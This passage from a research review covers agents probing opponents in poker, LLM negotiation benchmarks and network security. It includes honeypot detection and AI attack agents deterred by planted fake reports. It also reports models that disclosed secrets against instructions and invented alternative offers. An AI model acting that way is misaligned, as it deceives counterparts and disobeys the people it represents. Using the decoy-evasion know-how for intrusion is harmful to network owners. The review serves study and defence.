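5. Before playing the new strategy, the agent audits it by computing the exact loss against the most damaging opponent possible. If the loss is over the budget, the agent moves to a smaller $p$. If it is within the budget, the agent tries up to two larger values and keeps the largest that passes.
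6. The agent plays the audited strategy unchanged until the next set point. If no deviation is confirmed, it returns to the equilibrium.

The audit doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's profit but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. Many earlier methods based their guarantees on how they constructed the strategy, whereas Li and Huang's agent measures the finished strategy. In their main game, the audit takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to calculate the strategy.

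That game was Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. There were 24 scripted opponents. Half played the equilibrium except for one or two glaring blunders, and half deviated slightly at many decisions. Each match lasted 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand and an ante of one chip. One comparison method, a yes-or-no gate, played the equilibrium but used about one hand in ten to test a suspected weakness with a full counter-strategy. It switched completely to the counter-strategy once winnings from the test hands proved that the counter-strategy was profitable.

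| Method | Gain over equilibrium (chips a hand) | Largest worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | no limit |
| Mixture of best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Over the last fifth of each match, CS-RNR earned 6.2 times as much as the gate. The gate lost money against three opponents because it kept paying for tests without ever gathering enough evidence to switch. A probing rule with no stopping point can therefore lose money slowly to an opponent against whom equilibrium play alone would have broken even.

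The mixture earned slightly more than CS-RNR from the same opponent model, but CS-RNR was safer, because the mixture could have lost over 13 times the budget. Both earned less than a fifth of what was available with full knowledge. In a further 36,000 hands across three games, against opponents that adapted to the agent and sometimes set traps for it, no expected loss exceeded the audited limit by more than a small calculation error.

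Confirmation was slow when the opponent's errors were small and spread out. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand observations to confirm a shift in a frequency from 10 to 28 percent, and 800 hands supplied only 40 to 155 observations per group. Using a version of the confidence sequence that is tighter over long matches, they counted how many of the 12 opponents with small, scattered errors the agent could confirm and exploit:

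| Hands played | Six-card Leduc | Ten-card Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 2,400 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 5,000 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

In the ten-card game, the average gain after 5,000 hands was 0.007 chips a hand, out of about 0.38 available with full knowledge. Large blunders by the opponent didn't help if they were rare. Li and Huang set up three ten-card opponents from which a perfect counter-strategy could gain at least 1.3 chips a hand, but CS-RNR gained nothing from any of them in 800 hands. Each opponent blundered only when it held a pair and faced a raise, which happened too rarely for CS-RNR to confirm the blunder.

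CS-RNR doesn't look for such situations. It learns only from what its current strategy happens to reach, a weakness it shares with the 2011 program. Li and Huang suggest adding other ways of observing the opponent, and Guo's safe probes are an obvious candidate. Hidden information was not an obstacle in Liar's Dice, where both players reveal their dice at the end of every round, and CS-RNR earned 5.8 times as much as the gate in that game.

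### StratFormer: learning to exploit

The methods described so far calculate a response from explicit statistics. *StratFormer* instead trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to recognise and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em. The training opponents used 50 distorted versions of the equilibrium strategy, such as ones that call or raise too much.

In the first phase of training, the network learned to predict the opponent's next action while the agent played the equilibrium. The agent made a random legal move 15 percent of the time so that the training data included opponents' responses to unusual play. In the second phase, the network learned to play the best response. Against opponents that were hard to exploit, training also kept its play closer to the equilibrium. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only through its record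 of the current match, which includes running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation.

The test used 12 new opponents generated the same way. StratFormer did better than equilibrium play against 8 of them, and its average gain across all 12 was 0.106 big blinds per hand. Most of that came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821. Its average gain against the other eleven was about 0.04.

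Against a player that called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium, probably because it bluffed against someone who rarely folds. It also did 0.05 worse against the equilibrium itself. These losses are modest, but StratFormer has no audit or other way to limit them, and the test didn't include an opponent that tried to exploit the network. An agent could in principle run Li and Huang's audit on a learned strategy before using it, at least in a game this small.

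### Small games and steady opponents

All of these guarantees require the agent to calculate the worst case, which means going through the entire game. Six-card Leduc has 288 distinct situations in which a player must choose, while two-player no-limit hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini. Li and Huang's audit is exact only because their games are tiny, and they leave reliable approximations for full-size poker to future work. Guo's hold'em test covered only the end of a hand. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer ensures a fixed result.

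Programs for larger games look a few moves ahead and estimate what follows. Milec and colleagues point out that earlier programs of this kind assumed perfect play beyond that horizon, so they couldn't profit from the opponent's later mistakes. In their method, each player chooses at the horizon from a small set of complete strategies, and the opponent's set can include the opponent model. This more than doubled the agent's gains against opponents that erred beyond the horizon. But the agent is given the opponent model at the start, so the method doesn't address how to obtain one by probing.

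Ganzfried's consistency proof, Guo's recovery of the fold rates and Li and Huang's confidence sequences also assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed throughout the match. If it changes, the old hands distort the estimate. In one of Li and Huang's tests, the opponent played the equilibrium for 400 hands and then began making serious errors. The earlier hands diluted the evidence of those errors, and the agent was still playing the equilibrium when the match ended.

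The limits on losses don't depend on this assumption. Guo's floor and Li and Huang's audit hold for any opponent, including one that knows the agent's strategy and changes its own every hand. If the opponent's play shifts, an agent that probes safely can end up with a wrong model and waste money on probes, but its expected loss stays within the limit it chose.

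## Probing a counterpart in a negotiation

A negotiator can't calculate the risk of a probe from a deck of cards, as a poker player can, and much of that risk lies in what the other side learns. If an agent offers $55 for a bike, it tests the seller's price, but the seller now knows that the agent will pay at least $55. The answer is also harder to interpret than a call or a fold in poker, because a seller can refuse for several reasons.

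### How two offers narrow a reservation price

Suppose the seller asks for $75, and the agent considers reservation prices of $40, $50, $60 and $70 equally likely. The agent assumes that the seller never accepts or proposes less than its reservation price, and that it accepts an offer at or above that price half the time and otherwise holds out for more.

1. The agent offers $55 and the seller refuses. Sellers who need $60 or $70 would always refuse, and the other two would refuse half the time, so the probabilities become 17, 17, 33 and 33 percent.
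2. The seller lowers its price to $69. This rules out $70 and leaves 25, 25 and 50 percent.
3. The agent offers $58 and the seller refuses again. The probability of $60 rises to 67 percent, with 17 percent each for $40 and $50.

An offer of $60 would now be high enough for the seller under every remaining explanation. If the seller refused that too, the agent would learn how the seller bargains rather than what price it needs.

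The estimate depends heavily on how the seller is assumed to bargain. If the seller is a hard bargainer who refuses nine acceptable offers in ten, the same exchange leaves the probability that the seller's minimum is $60 at only 38 percent, compared with 33 percent from ruling out a minimum of $70 alone. Almost all the information then comes from the seller's price of $69. The seller has also learned that the agent will pay at least $58.

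The size of the seller's concession is further evidence. *TERMS-Bench*, a test of AI negotiators that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, has simulated sellers whose prices follow a simple rule, apart from some random noise:

$$p_k = p_{k-1} - \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - r)$$

Here $p_k$ is the seller's latest price, $r$ is its reservation price, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the remaining gap that it gives up each time. Urgent sellers have a larger $\lambda$ than aggressive ones. A drop from $75 to $69 implies a reservation price of $60 if $\lambda$ is 40 percent, but $45 if it is 20 percent. The agent can tell which is right from a third price. If the seller next asks for $65.40, its concession has shrunk by 40 percent, from $6 to $3.60, so $\lambda$ is 40 percent and the reservation price is $60. In TERMS-Bench, $\lambda$ also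 changes with the agent's own concessions, so this calculation works best if the agent keeps its concessions steady.

### What each probe reveals and gives away

An *opening offer* tests the price, but later bargaining tends to stay close to it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over ten terms of a car sale. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price. An agent that lets the other side open may learn something useful but end up bargaining around an unfavorable price.

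An agent's opening offer can also reveal what it knows. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether expected demand was 80 units or 40. Buyers who made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so the seller could infer demand from that offer. Game theory predicts the same openings in this setting, so the buyers weren't necessarily making a mistake.

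A *small concession* tests the counterpart's stance. In TERMS-Bench, a counterpart concedes less after the agent has conceded a lot, and this effect is more than three times as strong for aggressive counterparts as for conciliatory ones. An agent that gives up a few dollars and then sees the counterpart concede less has some evidence of aggression. But it can't take the dollars back, and the counterpart now knows that the agent had room to concede.

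With a *packaged choice*, the agent offers two deals that it values equally, such as the bike alone for $60 or the bike with a lock and delivery for $70. A seller who picks the second can probably supply the extras for less than $10. The agent learns this without asking about the seller's reservation price, but it also reveals that it values the extras at $10.

A *deadline* tests urgency. If the agent says it will buy another bike at six o'clock, a seller in a hurry should concede, while a patient one may let the deadline pass. Setting a deadline also reveals the agent's own timetable, which can cost it money. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, where each model played a copy of itself, both sides knew how much the other lost from delay. Buyers averaged 71 percent of the gains when the seller was the impatient side and 40 percent when the buyer was.

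A *direct question* costs no money, but the counterpart can lie. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human negotiations over a house with negotiations by four small OpenAI models. Listening and probing was the main strategy in 30 percent of the human cases and in under 5 percent for each model. Asking might work well against such models, since sellers running on three of the four often disclosed their reservation price early, against their instructions. But GPT-o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for people, so an agent should check a counterpart's answers against its later prices.

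These probes are poor tests of skill, because a high reservation price can produce the same responses. An offer that takes some calculation to evaluate would probably reveal more. Liang and Xu found that at least one side accepted a money-losing contract in 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations with itself and 20 percent of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The three strongest models in the study never did. Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. An agent that makes such an offer has to be willing to honour the contract if the counterpart accepts.

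### TERMS-Bench: counterparts with known secrets

When two language models bargain, a researcher can't easily tell whether one did well because it was skilled or because the other was weak. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating the counterpart. Each simulated counterpart has a hidden reservation price, a hidden urgency between 0 and 1, and a hidden stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed formulas determine its prices, when it accepts and when it walks away. A language model writes its messages but does not influence its decisions.

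The agent plays buyer or seller for up to ten rounds, with prices between 0 and 100. With each move, it reports its estimate of the three hidden traits, which the researchers compare with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on the same 1,800 negotiations. A deal was possible in 1,200. In the other 600, the seller's reservation price was higher than the buyer's, so any deal would have meant a loss for at least one side.

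The counterparts came in six families. Four differed in how strongly they reacted to the agent's recent offers and in whether their messages revealed their stance. The fifth had noisy prices and messages, and the sixth bargained aggressively and applied pressure. The table shows results for some of the models and for a simple program that concedes 30 percent of the distance to its reservation price with each offer. The share of the surplus is the agent's gain as a percentage of the gap between the two reservation prices, counting failed negotiations as zero.

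| Agent | Share of surplus (%) | Deals reached when possible (%) | Explicit exits when no deal was possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 99 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69 | 95 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | 99 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 | 99 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60 | 97 | 51 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52 | 100 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 52 | 100 |
| Fixed 30 percent concession | 39 | 100 | 0 |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal at least 95 percent of the time when one was possible, so the deal rate is a poor measure of how well they bargained. Doubao closed almost every deal but earned much less from each than Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini earned less than the simple program.

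The ranking didn't depend much on the artificial prices. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on eleven of the models, using price histories for 831 Amazon products. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, although the weaker models mostly did worse than before.

### Ten rounds of evidence, little learning

For every strong model, the combined error in its estimates of the hidden traits stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds of bargaining, when it should have shrunk. Their estimates of the reservation price were off by roughly 11 to 13 dollars on average, about half of the typical 25-dollar gap between the two reservation prices that the sides were bargaining over. The strong models named the correct stance 42 to 46 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

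Part of this may be a selection effect, since easy negotiations end early and difficult counterparts make up a larger share of the later rounds. But a negotiator that learned quickly from each response should still have shown some improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also found that all 13 models earned a smaller share of the surplus when a counterpart's messages reflected its true stance than when an otherwise identical counterpart sent neutral messages. The loss ranged from about 1 percentage point for GPT-5.4 to 7 for GPT-5.5, and for nine models it was unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle.

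When the researchers removed the counterpart's messages and left only its prices, Claude Opus 4.6's share rose from 67 to 71 percent and Grok 4.20's from 59 to 63 percent. With Amazon prices, the loss from informative messages shrank for all eleven models, probably because a known product price was a more reliable guide.

Zhang and colleagues then gave some of the models, in every round, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the hidden traits given everything that had happened so far. This closed 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a reference strategy that the researchers had computed from the counterparts' formulas. It closed 18 percent of the gap for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than before.

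The correct beliefs given to the models were based only on what the agent's own offers had revealed. If those offers were poor probes, even a perfect reasoner would still be uncertain, so the small benefit of supplying these beliefs doesn't show that the models were already reasoning well. When the researchers revealed the counterpart's actual traits instead, Claude Opus 4.7 overtook the reference strategy and Grok 4.20 closed nearly all of its gap, but GPT-4o-mini remained almost as far behind as before.

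### When no deal is possible

In the 600 negotiations where no deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models had a false-agreement rate of zero, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed once. These low rates partly reflect the setup, because the simulated counterpart never breaks its own reservation price, so a false agreement could happen only if the agent broke its own. Some models did offer or accept prices beyond their reservation price, including Qwen3.6-Plus in about 6 percent of these negotiations and GLM-5.1 in about 4 percent.

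Few of the models left when they should have. Among the strong models, the rate of explicit exits, in which the agent itself rejected the deal and ended the negotiation, ranged from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 51 percent for Kimi K2.6. In most of the other cases, the agent kept bargaining until the counterpart walked away. That did no harm in this test, but it would waste time in a real market, and a real counterpart might use the extra rounds to wear the agent down.

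An agent's exit rate is meaningful only alongside its deal rate. GPT-4o-mini ended every impossible negotiation itself, but it also failed to reach a deal in almost half of the possible ones, so its exits are weak evidence that it could tell the two apart. The evidence of judgement is stronger for Kimi K2.6, which left half of the impossible negotiations and closed 97 percent of the possible ones.

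### Knowing what the other side wants

In TERMS-Bench the agent has to infer the hidden traits. Cosentino and colleagues instead gave some of their agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities and tested whether it helped. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, model and warranty. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, mainly with Qwen3-235B, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The table gives Qwen's average results on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract.

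| Who received the list | Buyer | Seller | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069, more than three standard errors from zero, and the seller lost 0.044, which is within the range of chance. Knowing the buyer's priorities at least did not help the seller. When only the buyer had the list, the buyer gained a negligible 0.016.

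The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract beliefs from the agents' written reasoning, and found that midway through the negotiation, informed agents had identified more than 70 percent of the other side's top priorities, including which way it wanted each term to move. Sellers then tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead.

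A buyer that knows the seller cares most about a quick delivery should offer that in exchange for a lower price. Cosentino and colleagues tried to get agents to do this by having both write down, before each offer, one thing to concede, one thing to demand and the resulting package. Informed pairs then failed to reach a deal 20 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent without the template, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. The agents could write a sensible trade for one turn but didn't connect it to the next turn.

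The list showed only the order of the other side's priorities. The agents didn't know how much each term was worth to the other side or at what point it would walk away. An agent that knew those figures could have aimed for a specific contract.

### Bargaining between unequal models

Project Deal showed that people with the stronger model got better prices. Liang and Xu found the same within one company's models. GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 52 percent of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer took 42 percent. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out an average of 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini.

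The advantage of the stronger model was less reliable across companies. Liang and Xu paired the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as both buyers and sellers. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67 percent of the gains as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. So an agent that knows a counterpart is generally capable still can't be sure that it bargains well. Mammadli and colleagues similarly found that a model's rank in one game poorly predicted its rank in another.

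Prompts affected the results more than the model's developer or size did. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 to 67 percent depending on how patient the prompt made each side. Swapping the two models' roles changed it by about 17 points. An agent that judges skill by firmness could therefore mistake a weak model prompted to be patient for a strong one.

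Misjudging the seller may cost more than misjudging the buyer. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, which used older models, the choice of seller changed the average discount by 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while the choice of buyer changed it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Buyers with large budgets also settled more readily, so a seller might infer a buyer's budget from how quickly the buyer gives in.

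Shah and colleagues conclude the opposite, that better models don't negotiate better. But they tested only four small models, and each negotiated against itself. Any gain for the buyer was a loss for the same model as seller, so the prices can't show which model would have beaten another.

### Is the problem the probing or the use of its answers?

The evidence that agents fail to use what they know is strongest for weak models. In a separate TERMS-Bench experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini increasing amounts of information about the counterpart. The table shows the percentage of the surplus each model earned when the counterpart sent no messages.

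| What the agent knew | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the offers | 56 | 20 |
| The formulas, urgency and stance, but not the reservation price | 64 | 15 |
| Everything | 97 | 18 |

With full information, GPT-4o-mini reported nearly perfect beliefs but earned no more than before. Better probes would not help an agent like this, because it can't use what it learns to make a good offer.

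GPT-5's results suggest the opposite. It used the reservation price almost perfectly when given it, so it had lacked the information. However, no probe gives an agent the exact reservation price, and knowing it makes the task trivial because the agent only has to make an offer just inside it. Information about urgency and stance is harder to use because the agent has to plan several moves ahead, and GPT-5 gained only 8 points from it. Cosentino and colleagues' agents had similar trouble using information about the other side's priorities.

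The agents also seem to probe badly. In Liang and Xu's game, a seller that makes the first offer can design it so that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which reveals the buyer's type in one move. The models instead proposed an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand. Negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Shah and colleagues also found that models rarely ask probing questions, although their models were small.

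Better instructions can improve an agent's bargaining without giving it any new information. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite GPT-5's instructions, testing each version on practice negotiations. The final instructions were to open ambitiously, concede in shrinking steps and leave if prices weren't converging. With them, the agent closed 38 percent of the gap to a strategy with full information. Its deal rate fell by about 7 percentage points, but it earned more overall.

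For a strong model, these results suggest aiming probes mainly at the reservation price, rather than at stance or priorities.

No agent in these experiments was asked to estimate its counterpart's skill. The simulated counterparts in TERMS-Bench differ in stance and urgency, but they all follow the same formulas, so they don't differ in skill. Cosentino and colleagues used the same model on both sides. Liang and Xu varied the counterpart's skill, but they measured its effect on profits and didn't ask the agents whether they had noticed it.

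## Probing in computer security

When an intruder breaks into a computer network, the intruder and the defender have to assess each other. The defender may see only a few odd logins, and has to judge how skilled the intruder is and whether to remove it at once or keep watching. The intruder sees a list of machines, some of which may be *honeypots*, decoys that hold nothing of value and log everything an attacker does. It has to decide which machines are real and whether to give up. An honest agent that meets an unfamiliar server has to answer a similar question, though it may need the owner's permission to test anything.

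### Watching an intruder or removing it

Suppose a defender finds an intruder on one machine. Cleaning that machine costs $10,000 and removes an unskilled intruder. A skilled intruder has a second way in, so it will come back after the clean-up and do $200,000 of damage. Rebuilding the whole network costs $60,000 and removes either kind. If the defender thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the intruder is skilled, cleaning costs $50,000 on average, including the damage, so it is cheaper than rebuilding, but rebuilding becomes cheaper if that chance is above 25 percent.

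The defender can also watch for an hour first. Suppose a skilled intruder shows signs of expertise in 60 percent of hours, and an unskilled one does so in 10 percent. If the defender sees a sign, the probability that the intruder is skilled rises to 60 percent, and the defender rebuilds. If no sign appears, the probability falls to 10 percent, and the defender cleans up at an average cost of $30,000. The average cost across both cases is $36,000, so the evidence is worth $14,000.

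But the intruder can also do damage during that hour. If an unskilled intruder does $3,000 of damage an hour and a skilled one $28,000, the expected damage is $8,000, and watching still saves $6,000 on average. Watching for a second hour isn't worth the damage. After a quiet first hour, more evidence would be worth $4,500, but the expected damage is $5,500. After a sign of skill, the expected damage from another hour is $18,000, and even if that hour were quiet, the probability that the intruder is skilled would still be 40 percent, high enough to call for rebuilding.

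This is a stopping problem like the one with the practice problems, except that a probe costs more when the intruder seems more skilled. The cost also depends on where the intruder is. If the intruder is next to a customer database and would do $20,000 of damage an hour, the defender should act immediately. Booz Allen, a consultancy, similarly advises defenders to engage for longer in low-risk areas to gather intelligence and to act fast near critical systems.

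Current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the same trade-off without numbers. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced a 2012 guide, tells organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It also warns that an organisation that doesn't look for signs of the attack on other machines may underestimate it and let it continue there, which is the danger of the quick clean-up in the example.

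The guidance also covers moving an attacker into a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the defender can watch them. Nelson and colleagues say the response team should first discuss this with the legal department. They caution that delaying containment can be dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems.

Better isolation reduces the damage an attacker can do while being watched. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads a web application's source code before deployment and plans decoys for it. Once a router confirms that a client is an attacker, it sends all of that client's later requests, including working exploits, to an isolated copy of the application. If such a copy cut the damage in the example to $1,000 an hour, a second hour of watching would be worthwhile after a quiet first hour. But the real application is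 exposed until the router confirms the attacker.

### Decoys as a signalling game

In a *signalling game*, one player knows something private and chooses what to show, and the other sees it and acts. Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, study a game in which the defender knows which machines are real and can disguise a decoy as a normal machine or a normal machine as a decoy. They look for equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

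*Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example. A network has one real server, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to an attacker. The defender adds one decoy and chooses which value it appears to have. The attacker sees both apparent values and attacks one machine, gaining its value if it is real and nothing if it is a decoy. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The table shows the attacker's average gain.

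| Real server | Decoy looks like | Attacker sees | Gain from attacking a 1 | Gain from attacking a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Worth 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Worth 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Worth 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | – | 1 |

The network does best when the decoy copies the real server's value. The attacker can then only guess which machine is real, and it gains 0.75 on average. The attacker can always get that average by picking a machine at random, so neither side can improve on this result. If the decoy always looked worth 2, an attacker who saw a 1 and a 2 would know that the 1 was real. The attacker would then gain 1 on average, whichever server the network had.

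Píbil and colleagues assume that an attacker who tests one machine before attacking correctly identifies a real server 90 percent of the time and a decoy 70 percent of the time. If the attacker tests one of the two machines at random, attacks it if it seems real and otherwise attacks the other, it hits the real server 80 percent of the time. Its average gain rises to 1.2, and the defender cannot lower that gain by disguising the machines differently.

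The test is valuable because its result depends on what the machine really is. Píbil and colleagues point out that in Carroll and Grosu's model the defender fully controls the result, so a rational defender makes it random and the attacker ignores it. Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games*, cover intermediate cases, where the attacker detects a deception with some probability. Such detection always helps the attacker, but it sometimes helps the defender too.

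Píbil and colleagues also solved the game for five real servers with four possible values and up to five decoys. When every decoy looked as valuable as possible, adding more than one brought almost no benefit. Under the optimal strategy, which mixed the disguises, the attacker's gains kept falling as the defender added decoys. When the attacker had three tests, the defender made more of the decoys look like the most valuable servers. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of machines, so the method is practical only for small networks.

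### When an intruder should give up

In the small example, the attacker loses nothing by attacking a decoy, so it never has a reason to leave. Suppose instead that it gains 2 from a real machine and loses 6 from a decoy, because the decoy exposes the attacker's methods. It should then withdraw if the chance of a decoy is above 25 percent. If eight real machines and two decoys look alike, attacking is worthwhile. A third decoy raises the chance to 27 percent, so the attacker should withdraw, which protects all eight real machines.

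*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), which deals with computers that control physical equipment, finds three kinds of equilibrium, depending on the share of decoys. A defender can also scare intruders away by making real machines look like decoys, the idea behind *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, but a defender who wants to study an intruder needs it to stay.

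*Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) models an attacker that chooses each turn whether to take over one more machine or leave with what it has. The defender sees only alerts, some of them false, and ends the game after a set number, which leaves the attacker with nothing. The defender sets this limit at roughly the number of alerts it expects by the time the attacker has triggered one. If an attack triggers an alert 10 percent of the time and a false alarm occurs in 20 percent of turns, the limit is two alerts.

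Galinkin and colleagues ran a million trials for each of 400 combinations of the two rates. An attacker that knew the rates and could see the alert count took 9.47 machines on average. One that knew the rates but couldn't see the count took 3.82. One that knew neither and had ten attempts to learn took 2.38.

The attacker that couldn't see the count had to decide in advance when to leave. With the rates above, it would plan to stay for about seven turns. On average, it escaped with its gains 98 percent of the time, partly because it left after a single move whenever an attack was more likely than not to trigger an alert. When both rates were 1 percent, it planned to stay for about 98 turns and escaped only 41 percent of the time.

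False alarms made little difference to an attacker that could see the count, but they could scare off one that couldn't. If attacks trigger an alert only 1 percent of the time, raising the false-alarm rate from 1 to 50 percent halves the planned stay to about 50 turns. Galinkin and colleagues note that a defender who assumes an all-knowing attacker will shut systems down too readily, which harms its users. Their defender follows a fixed rule, so the simulation doesn't show how an attacker would fare against a defender that watches and adapts.

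### The Tularosa study

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa study, which provides the best evidence on human attackers. Professional security testers spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half the testers, the network also had 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but couldn't be broken into. The researchers told some testers in each group that there might be deception on the network.

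The analysis covers 123 testers. The table shows the average number of successful exploits they reported and the average number of alerts that their use of one well-known Windows exploit would have raised on real machines.

| Condition | Successful exploits reported | Exploit alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 2.3 | 2.90 |
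| Decoys, told | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys clearly slowed the testers down, even those who had been told about possible deception. Every tester on a network with decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. Those who had been told set off their first alert after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the others, apparently because some went looking for the deception.

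The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although some testers blamed decoys that didn't exist. One said that the network "was filled with deception" and that most of the day had gone down "rabbit holes".

The evidence on giving up is weaker. Testers who faced decoys without a warning often repeated exploits that had failed, and they saw nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. Half as many warned testers as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy (11 compared with 22). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that warned attackers may abandon a target sooner, but they say this needs more research. The testers had only a day and faced no real consequences, so they had less reason to give up than a criminal would.

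### AI agents and decoys

Language models seem to fall for traps more often than people do. The security company Horizon3 showed 21 models 174 fake snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and server logs, and asked them to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that the models fell for about 78 percent of the traps, compared with 37 percent for human testers. Even when a model had recognised a trap in its reasoning, it chose to attack it about 73 percent of the time. The models answered a single prompt without any tools, and attacking a trap had no consequences, so the results may be weak evidence of whether a working agent would withdraw.

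Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, ran 773 tests for *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). Agents based on seven models had two hours to attack a cloud system. One defence was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. For four of the models, it cut the runs that reached any objective from 39 out of 40 to 2 out of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, although the targets were open to attack. A report found on the defender's system should have been weak evidence, because the defender could have planted it.

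OpenAI's Astra was harder to deter. It still reached an objective in 8 out of 10 runs when Tracebit used all nine techniques together, although it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9. Tracebit left out runs in which a model refused or the provider blocked it, so refusals didn't inflate the results. It did only about ten runs for each combination of model and defence. Tracebit says that more capable models have been harder to deceive.

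A warning about decoys may help or hinder an agent, depending on how specific it is. In an earlier Tracebit experiment modelled on the Tularosa study, according to hrbrmstr, telling agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. By contrast, *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified open-source decoys 97 percent of the time when its prompt listed specific clues, compared with 19 percent without them. A vague warning gives an agent reason to doubt every machine without helping it tell which ones to avoid.

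Falling for a decoy is poor evidence that an attacker is unskilled. Only one of the professional testers in the Tularosa study correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes. The models in the Horizon3 study fell for decoys about twice as often as people did, but they found 77 percent of the real vulnerabilities, compared with 44 percent for people. A defender who chose the $10,000 clean-up after seeing such an agent attack an obvious decoy might be making the $200,000 mistake.

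## Counterparts that hide or fake their skill

A skilled intruder who wants the defender to choose the cheap clean-up can attack an obvious decoy on purpose to look unskilled. Most low-stakes probes have this problem, because the counterpart loses little by failing them deliberately.

### How little faking it takes

In the practice-problem example, weak players miss a problem 60 percent of the time and strong players 20 percent. One problem is worth 1.60 dollars to the agent before its cost. But a strong player who wants the game has a reason to miss more often. If strong players miss a share $q$ of the problems and the agent engages after an error, the value of the problem in dollars is

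$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 10 \;-\; 0.5 \times q \times 14 \;=\; 3 - 7q$$

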